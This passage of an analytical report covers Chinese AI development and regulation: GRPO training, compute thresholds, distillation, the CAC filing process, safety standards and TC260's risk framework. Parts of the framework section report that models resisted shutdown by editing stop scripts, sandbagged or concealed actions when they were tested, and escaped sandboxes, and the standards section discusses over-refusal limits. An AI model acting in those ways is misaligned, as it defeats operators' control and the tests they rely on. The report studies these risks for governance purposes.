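The savings described so far make each calculation cheaper. DeepSeek also found a cheaper way to do reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The previous standard method trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt would turn out. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without the second network. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward r, and the average of the group serves as the expected result. The score, or "advantage", of answer i is

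A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

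DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 described an experimental version, R1-Zero, which was trained from V3's base model using rewards for correct answers, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Rewards for correct answers don't train a model to refuse harmful requests, so DeepSeek gave the released R1 further training with a separate reward for harmless answers.

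GRPO is still in use. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agentic work, each on worked examples and then with GRPO. A single model then wrote its own answers, and training pushed its choice of each token towards the specialists' choices. Moonshot similarly merged nine in-house teacher models into K3. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek reported no new post-training algorithms. It changed the data instead, using automated systems to produce more tasks and more environments for the model to practise in.

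### How much computing power the models took

A common estimate of the calculation needed for pretraining is C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about twice as many operations when training corrects the error, which makes six in all. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives

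6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

European and Californian law both use such totals to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The threshold in California's law on frontier models is 10^26. Training V3 took a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the Californian one.

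The same formula gives estimates for later models. The figures for Kimi K2 come from *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
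| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

These are underestimates, because the formula leaves out post-training and much of the computation in attention. The EU counts all the computation used for training, so V4 Pro may well be over its threshold, and Kimi K3 almost certainly is. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens, about as many as K2 was trained on. With V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25. But Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold in pretraining.

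A fixed threshold on computation also becomes less effective as methods improve. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1 Flash performed about as well as the base version of V4 Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the estimated computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that K3's design and training make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Developers have an interest in reporting large gains, but even a smaller gain would let a model well under a threshold match an older one above it.

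### The $5.6 million figure

When R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, many reports said that DeepSeek had built it for less than $6 million. The number comes from the V3 report, in which DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The hours are believable, because dividing 3.3 × 10^24 training operations by them gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. A well-run training job can achieve that rate, which is a third of the H100's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers.

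The figure covers a single successful training run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments that test one design choice at a time. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the experiments alone cost more than the final run at both MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its computing for research and development cost more than twice the figure.

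Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s in one overseas data centre without a licence. At V3's training speed, those chips would take about five months to repeat V3's training run and about 15 months to repeat V4 Pro's. That is enough to build a modest model, but hardly enough to keep up with the leaders.

### Distillation

Efficient designs explain how Chinese companies can train strong models on limited hardware. They are a weaker explanation for why the gap with American models has not widened, because the companies publish their methods and American developers can use them too. Epoch AI makes this argument and considers distillation the more promising way for a company with few chips to keep up. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it much of the benefit of research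 that the stronger model's developer funded.

DeepSeek tested distillation by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It helps most with narrow skills. A developer that wants a good general reasoner still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

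By early 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and after K3's release in July, senior Trump officials called the practice stealing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese firms conducting "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" could face sanctions, Transformer reported. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

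The public evidence suggests that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese models have kept up. OpenAI hid o1's full written reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it for R1. R1-Zero also showed that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning without such examples. The mixture-of-experts designs and compressed caches did not come from Claude's answers either. But this evidence doesn't show how much distillation has added since then. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have drawn as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Transformer wrote in July that nobody knew how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own ingenuity.

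A distilled model also does not reliably inherit its teacher's safety training. If a developer collects only answers about code and mathematics, the new model sees few refusals to learn from. Training on such examples can even weaken refusals that a model has already learned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama chat model on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Both became more willing to answer harmful requests, although the examples were not meant to teach that.

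Traits can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also developed a preference for owls, but only when both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model. Claude and the Chinese models have different bases, so Claude's caution is unlikely to pass to them this way. The effect is more plausible when a company merges specialist models built on its own base model, as DeepSeek did for V4, and it could transfer flaws as easily as good traits.

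## What a chatbot must pass before it opens to the public in China

A Chinese company needs state approval before it can open a chatbot to the public in China, no matter how it built the model. It needs no approval if it uses the model only internally. Officials review chatbots mainly for content security, and no rule requires them to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In 2023, companies waited months for approval to launch finished chatbots.

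### Who has to file

Seven government departments issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August. According to AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

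In *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise found that this condition generally covered every generative AI product open to the public, even though it sounds narrow. Bit Wise spoke in 2024 to Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The older algorithm registry, dating from 2022, was largely a formality. The newer filing for generative AI was much harder because officials tested the model itself.

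### From finished model to launch

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou has finished training a model and wants to open a chatbot. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out what happens next:

1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It assesses its own model, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
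3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it finds a problem, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time.
5. The CAC issues a filing number or turns the application down, in which case the company has to file again.

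The documents include the safety assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with content filters and one without, so officials can see the model's unfiltered output.

An app that only calls a model someone else has filed can use a simpler process called registration. The local office handles it, and the app's maker does not have to submit a safety assessment.

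The government doesn't publish its test questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises a July 2024 Financial Times report, describes a series of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Officials also looked at training data and safety procedures. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI all had to take part, according to a passage from the Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

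The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the tests had taken months of trial and error. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may keep doing this for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many applications stall.

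Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots in 2024, because the CAC could test a model before launch and block its release.

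A service can receive its filing number months before it launches. Apple's AI service for iPhones completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. Apple's partner Alibaba expected the features to reach Chinese users in December, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026).

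The latest count from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. These figures count services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

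### The safety standard

Companies assess their models against a detailed standard. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the new standard, along with universities and state bodies. The new standard is formally voluntary, but one purpose stated in its introduction is to support filing.

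The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks in five categories.

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
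| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

Before testing, the company has to build its own library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also needs three sets of questions: at least 2,000 that might draw out bad answers, covering all 31 risks, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The company updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. It then samples from its data and questions and compares the results with fixed limits.

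| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
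| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Without the last limit, a model could easily pass the 90% test by refusing nearly every question, because it would produce almost no forbidden content. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Developers therefore have to train the model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than simply avoid the subject.

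Suppose the Guangzhou model gives acceptable answers to 940 of 1,000 risky questions, or 94%, and refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97%. It passes both tests. But training has made it overcautious, so it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8%, including harmless ones about the customs of an ethnic minority. The limit is 5%, or 15 questions. The company retrains the model until it wrongly refuses only 12. If the retrained model now refuses only 279 of the questions it should refuse, or 93%, it fails that test instead, because the minimum is 285, or 95%.

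The 90% minimum applies to the score across all the risks combined. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a company might devote only 50 to a particular risk, and about 25 of these would appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5%. A pass is therefore weak evidence about any single risk, especially a rare one.

The company also writes its own questions and may do the whole assessment itself. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260-003 made specific people accountable for an in-house assessment by requiring the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment's safety and legal parts to sign the report. Officials also run their own tests.

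### Training, filters and monitoring

Developers do much of the safety work in post-training. The standard suggests that they retrain the model with their bank of risky questions and then test it again. They can also train it on examples of safe answers, each of which a reviewer must approve. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before filtering, so a company can't meet it by blocking a badly trained model's worst answers.

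Chatbots in China also have filters. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu described filters that made users restart the conversation if a forbidden term appeared in a question or an answer. In early 2024 Yu put political questions to Chinese models on their own websites in China and to versions of them on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share open weights. Alibaba's Qwen gave the answer on Hugging Face that people should be free to mock national leaders, but on a Chinese site its answer was that this depended on the political system. The answers from DeepSeek's model were close to the government's position in both places, which suggests that training, and not just filters, had shaped them. The test was small, though, and some models gave different answers when Yu repeated a question.

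Some companies appear to tighten their filters after approval. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a rewrite of a Financial Times report, cites a Shanghai developer who said that models had to answer questions during the CAC's tests but attracted less attention once they were live. Developers of some major models then blocked every question about Xi to avoid trouble. If the Shanghai developer is right, the limit on refusals matters less after approval than during the tests. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that none of three leading Chinese chatbots would give any information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize.

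The provider's legal duties continue after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who use the service to break the law. The national standard adds requirements for staff to monitor the service and for a new internal assessment after every important update. TC260-003 set the threshold for measures such as suspending a user at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 version lets the provider choose the threshold.

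Regulators also look for services that never filed. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 against unfiled models and misuse of AI. By June, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal or non-compliant material and taken down over 2,700 AI agents. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can order a provider to correct a problem and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

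Filed services don't always follow the rules either. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspections of filed and registered services. According to Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局* (2026), more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. Leading developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers, although the standard makes the provider responsible for both. The bureau stressed that filing is required for entry but doesn't prove that a service is safe. It also found that most operators focused on reducing wrong outputs and neglected other risks, such as attacks that extract personal data. In its translation, CSET had already questioned whether the authorities could enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive and fast-moving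 industry.

### The wait in 2023

The Chinese government was most clearly willing to hold back the country's own companies in the first months after GPT-4. Baidu could not fully open ERNIE Bot to the public until 31 August 2023, five and a half months after presenting it. In the meantime, its waiting list grew to about 1.2 million, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie Bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) names eight organisations in the first group to get approval, including ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

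The CAC published draft rules in April, while companies waited, and the final version was more lenient. On 31 July, two weeks before the rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the licences needed in China (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The first approvals came 16 days after the rules took effect, evidently sooner than investors had expected. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called the approvals a "positive surprise", and Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% (The Star, 2023, *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval*).

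This delay is good evidence that the Chinese government will hold back commercially important products when it worries about what they might output. It did so even though Chinese companies were well behind and eager to catch up. But the delay hurt Baidu less at home than it would have in an open market, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT to the public in China. Baidu may also have needed some of the time to improve its product, since it had shown only recorded demonstrations in March. The episode also doesn't show that officials would delay a launch over frontier risks, because they were not reviewing for those.

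### Regulating services or models

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers services sold to other businesses. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) describes two readings among lawyers. Under one, a closed service for specific client companies that use it only internally is not offered to the public. Under the other, a standard service that any business can buy may well be.

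Uploading a model's weights does not trigger filing either, since the requirement applies to running a public service, though other rules may apply. In October 2026 an account linked to state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The report followed draft export controls on some AI technology, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

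The larger omission is that the standard includes no test for dangerous capabilities, although a reviewer might count instructions for making a weapon as content prohibited by law. The earlier TC260-003 urged providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to models that could help create malware or biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard dropped the advice altogether. TC260 covers such risks in its non-binding national risk framework.

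There is still a reasonable case for regulating services. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June 2026, and most of them presumably did so through a hosted service, where the provider's safeguards apply and the provider can correct the model for everyone at once. Many of the harms the police bureau described, such as fake disaster videos and material for telephone and online fraud, are common enough to show up in monitoring. The danger also depends on how a model is used. It may need stronger protections as a medical adviser than as a writing aid, and the standard requires providers to match protections to the setting. Exempting research also spares universities a political review of every experimental model, including those they build to study safety.

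This argument is strongest for frequent harms that each do limited damage. It is weaker for frontier risks, where a single attacker could do enormous damage and might choose downloaded weights because nobody monitors their use. Loss of control could also begin inside the company, before there is any public service to regulate.

China could test for dangerous capabilities without abandoning its focus on services. Ng pointed out in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that regulators could add questions about biological weapons to the safety assessment that companies already submit. Ng works at Concordia AI, an AI safety research organisation based in Beijing and Singapore. Reviewers already receive accounts without the company's filters, which they would need to start such tests. But the results would come too late for a model that a company was already using internally or had released for download.

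## What the national risk framework says about catastrophic harm

TC260, the committee behind the chatbot safety standard, deals with weapons and loss of control in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. The framework is guidance, so no company has to follow it. But it is probably the Chinese state's fullest public account of catastrophic risks from AI, and earlier versions have led to some formal standards.

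The CAC oversees the work. For version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 drew on companies, the CAC's data and technology centre, a cyberspace research academy and other institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei, two of the companies the guidance is meant to influence, contributed to version 2.0.

### Three classes of risk

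TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where they come from:

- Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as unreliable models, opaque algorithms, poisoned training data and flaws in chips or software.
- Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. They include agents exceeding their authority, robots injuring people and automated cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. The most extreme is AI escaping human control.

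The framework has no separate class for catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its testers belongs under inherent risks, while an agent that attacks a computer network belongs under application risks. TC260 also lists many risks that have little to do with catastrophe, such as foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, which it counts as an inherent safety risk. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, notes that the framework covers threats to ideological security and algorithms that narrow what people see, which American lists of AI risks leave out.

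The technical countermeasures are grouped into the same three classes, so a developer can look up a risk and find the matching measures. A separate chapter on what government and industry should do proposes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision and, in some conditions, without liability. Officials quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) described three layers of assessment: companies test their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks.

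One of those officials, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, also said important tests were still missing. He wanted regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of models' safeguards. None of these tests would measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

The guidelines for developers and users cover four stages: research and development, deployment, operation and use. Version 2.0 had more than 30 measures arranged by stage. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists measures such as the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs during operation. These are ordinary good practice in software engineering. They would help a company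 notice and undo a failure, but they do not set thresholds at which it must stop.

### How the warnings changed

The framework's passages on loss of control have moved from speculation to reported incidents. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and, as Sheehan and Singer report, suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

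In version 3.0, TC260 says that some models have refused to shut down and have changed or disabled the script meant to stop them. It also describes models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of isolated environments and into real systems while trying to raise their test scores. The last description fits an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and intruded on Hugging Face. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety tests, on which its three layers of assessment depend. It also warns that models are beginning to improve themselves, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks".

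The framework became more specific about weapons between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Version 1.0 mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" and named retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, as a way for extremists to get that knowledge. The proposal to keep sensitive material out of training data would not fully address this risk, because a model could still retrieve some of that material later.

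Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks in more detail. TC260 warns that attackers can now launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might attack a system that blocks it without being told to. Among other official documents, China's arms control white paper discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but none of the other ways AI could assist with weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

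TC260 first gave open models serious attention in version 2.0. It warned that defects in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models made it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer found the remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 only recommended better assessment of how flaws spread. In version 3.0, TC260 describes the problem more precisely, explaining that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. TC260 also criticises closed models, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. It calls for stronger safety management of open-source software and models, but Chinese leaders still favour open release, and the government has so far placed only narrow limits on it.

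### Grading a hypothetical model

Since version 2.0, the framework has included an Appendix 1 with principles for grading risk. A grader considers the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and chooses safety measures to match. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 has five grades, and regulators for each industry are supposed to add their own detailed rules.

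Suppose a company builds an open-weight model that can work on its own for hours. A small museum uses it to draft captions, which a curator checks, and a power company connects it to the controls of a provincial electricity grid. The grades in the table are estimates, since they depend largely on the detailed rules for each industry.

| Factor | Museum | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | An error means a wrong caption | An error could black out hospitals and factories |
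| Level of intelligence | High | High |
| Scale | One institution | Millions of people |
| Likely grade, from 1 (lowest) to 5 | 1 or 2 | 5 |

So the same model gets two very different grades. That is sensible for most accidents, because the museum doesn't need the grid operator's precautions. But before the model is used, the grader knows only its level of intelligence and has to guess the scenario and the scale. If a terrorist then downloads the weights to get help with a pathogen, the scale is one user and nobody grades the scenario.

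A frontier safety framework would instead assess the model itself, so a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would need stronger safeguards wherever it was used. The EU's threshold for training computation also applies regardless of how a model is used. Under the Chinese framework, a high level of intelligence can raise a grade, but no amount of computation or test result obliges the developer to act.

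### Agents

China's most specific work on loss of control concerns agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first Chinese document to treat agents systematically as a subject of their own, rather than just as products built on language models. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. It also says users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

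Mondaq's legal analysis *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* classes the text containing these provisions as a policy document, although press reports call them rules or requirements. The government uses the document to tell officials and companies what it wants, and regulators can build on the text. A company that ignores it may still face liability under existing laws on cybersecurity, data or personal information if its agent causes harm.

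Appendix 2 of version 3.0 adds a framework for managing an agent throughout its life. As OhmyNews describes it, the operator

1. gives each agent its own identity, so that people can trace its actions;
2. grants only the permissions that the task needs;
3. requires a person to approve high-risk operations;
4. withdraws the agent's credentials and clears any remaining processes when it retires.

For the grid agent, this could mean allowing read-only access to most equipment and requiring an engineer's approval before it disconnects a power line. If the agent misunderstood an instruction, it could do little damage without the engineer's approval. These controls also offer some protection against an agent that is trying to deceive its operators, because they limit what it can do whatever its intentions. They are weaker if the agent can break out of its environment or persuade the engineer to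 approve a harmful action, and TC260 reports that models have broken out.

TC260 had published a 90-page preparatory report in the spring. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them planned for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are immediate problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI saw some concern about loss of human control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

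China has since begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Companies would have to comply with the standard, unlike everything else described here.

### What Xi and the regulators said

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American AI safety organisation, quotes him as saying that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as his first known reference to loss of control in connection with AI.

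The specialists at DigiChina disagreed about what would follow. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. Arcesati was not sure that China's leaders shared the international safety community's worry about models with goals of their own. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal had used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a real change in emphasis but thought it might be opportunistic, since concern about safety helps China's claim to global leadership.

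Xi's speech shaped TC260's official guidance within two months. He had called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and in September TC260 used almost the same words in the framework's principle on preventing loss of control. The similar wording shows only that the drafters were paying attention to him.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, described five security challenges. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she warned of frontier models that, during safety tests, had bypassed their sandboxes (closed test environments) and reached real production systems. She also said that AI was lowering the barriers to work in biology and genetics, but she described this as a danger to research ethics and did not mention weapons. The last challenge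 she listed was "technological hegemony", which she said included misleading test reports meant to discredit other countries' models. If that view is common at the CAC, Chinese regulators may dismiss some foreign evidence about dangerous capabilities in Chinese models.

State security minister Chen Yixin published a list of six AI risks on 13 September, the day before version 3.0 came out, and AI escaping human control was not among them. According to Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he put threats to political security first and also discussed cyberattacks, leaks of secrets and military uses.

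| Text | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary guidance from a standards committee |
| Agent policy | May 2026 | Government policy; directs regulators and companies, but is not a law |
| Xi's speech | July 2026 | No legal force; strong political signal to officials |
| Wang Lihong's warnings | September 2026 | No legal force; indicate the regulator's concerns |
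| National standard for agent safety | Still in draft | Mandatory once it takes effect |

### From guidance to binding rules, or a substitute for them

In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 of the framework a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. Companies therefore have a reason to follow it even without a legal duty.

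Guidance has also turned into standards before. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States, where a comparable framework from January 2023 has remained voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that plans for technical standards also include frontier risks.

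The sceptical reading is that the government publishes guidance on catastrophic risks to avoid regulating them. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. A national AI law has also stalled. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, though in the same sentence it makes preventing risks the starting point and goal. The framework also has diplomatic uses. When journalists asked about American researchers' warnings of extinction, the Foreign Ministry cited version 3.0 as part of China's efforts, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

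The sceptics' best evidence is that the finished standards give frontier risks less attention than the plans did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards still concentrated on current harms. The chatbot standard dropped its predecessor's advice about deception and weapons. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that TC260's emergency-response guide, published in September 2025, a week after version 2.0, does not explicitly address frontier risks either. A state-affiliated think tank gave one possible reason when it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

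Both readings are partly right, because TC260 does turn guidance into standards, but so far mostly on problems that existing products already cause. That makes binding rules on loss of control more likely than binding rules on weapons. Agents already delete files, leak data and exceed their permissions, so regulators can justify controls on them without settling how likely an AI takeover is. Although even one serious incident involving biological weapons would be unacceptable, no comparable series of everyday incidents has pushed them up the agenda.

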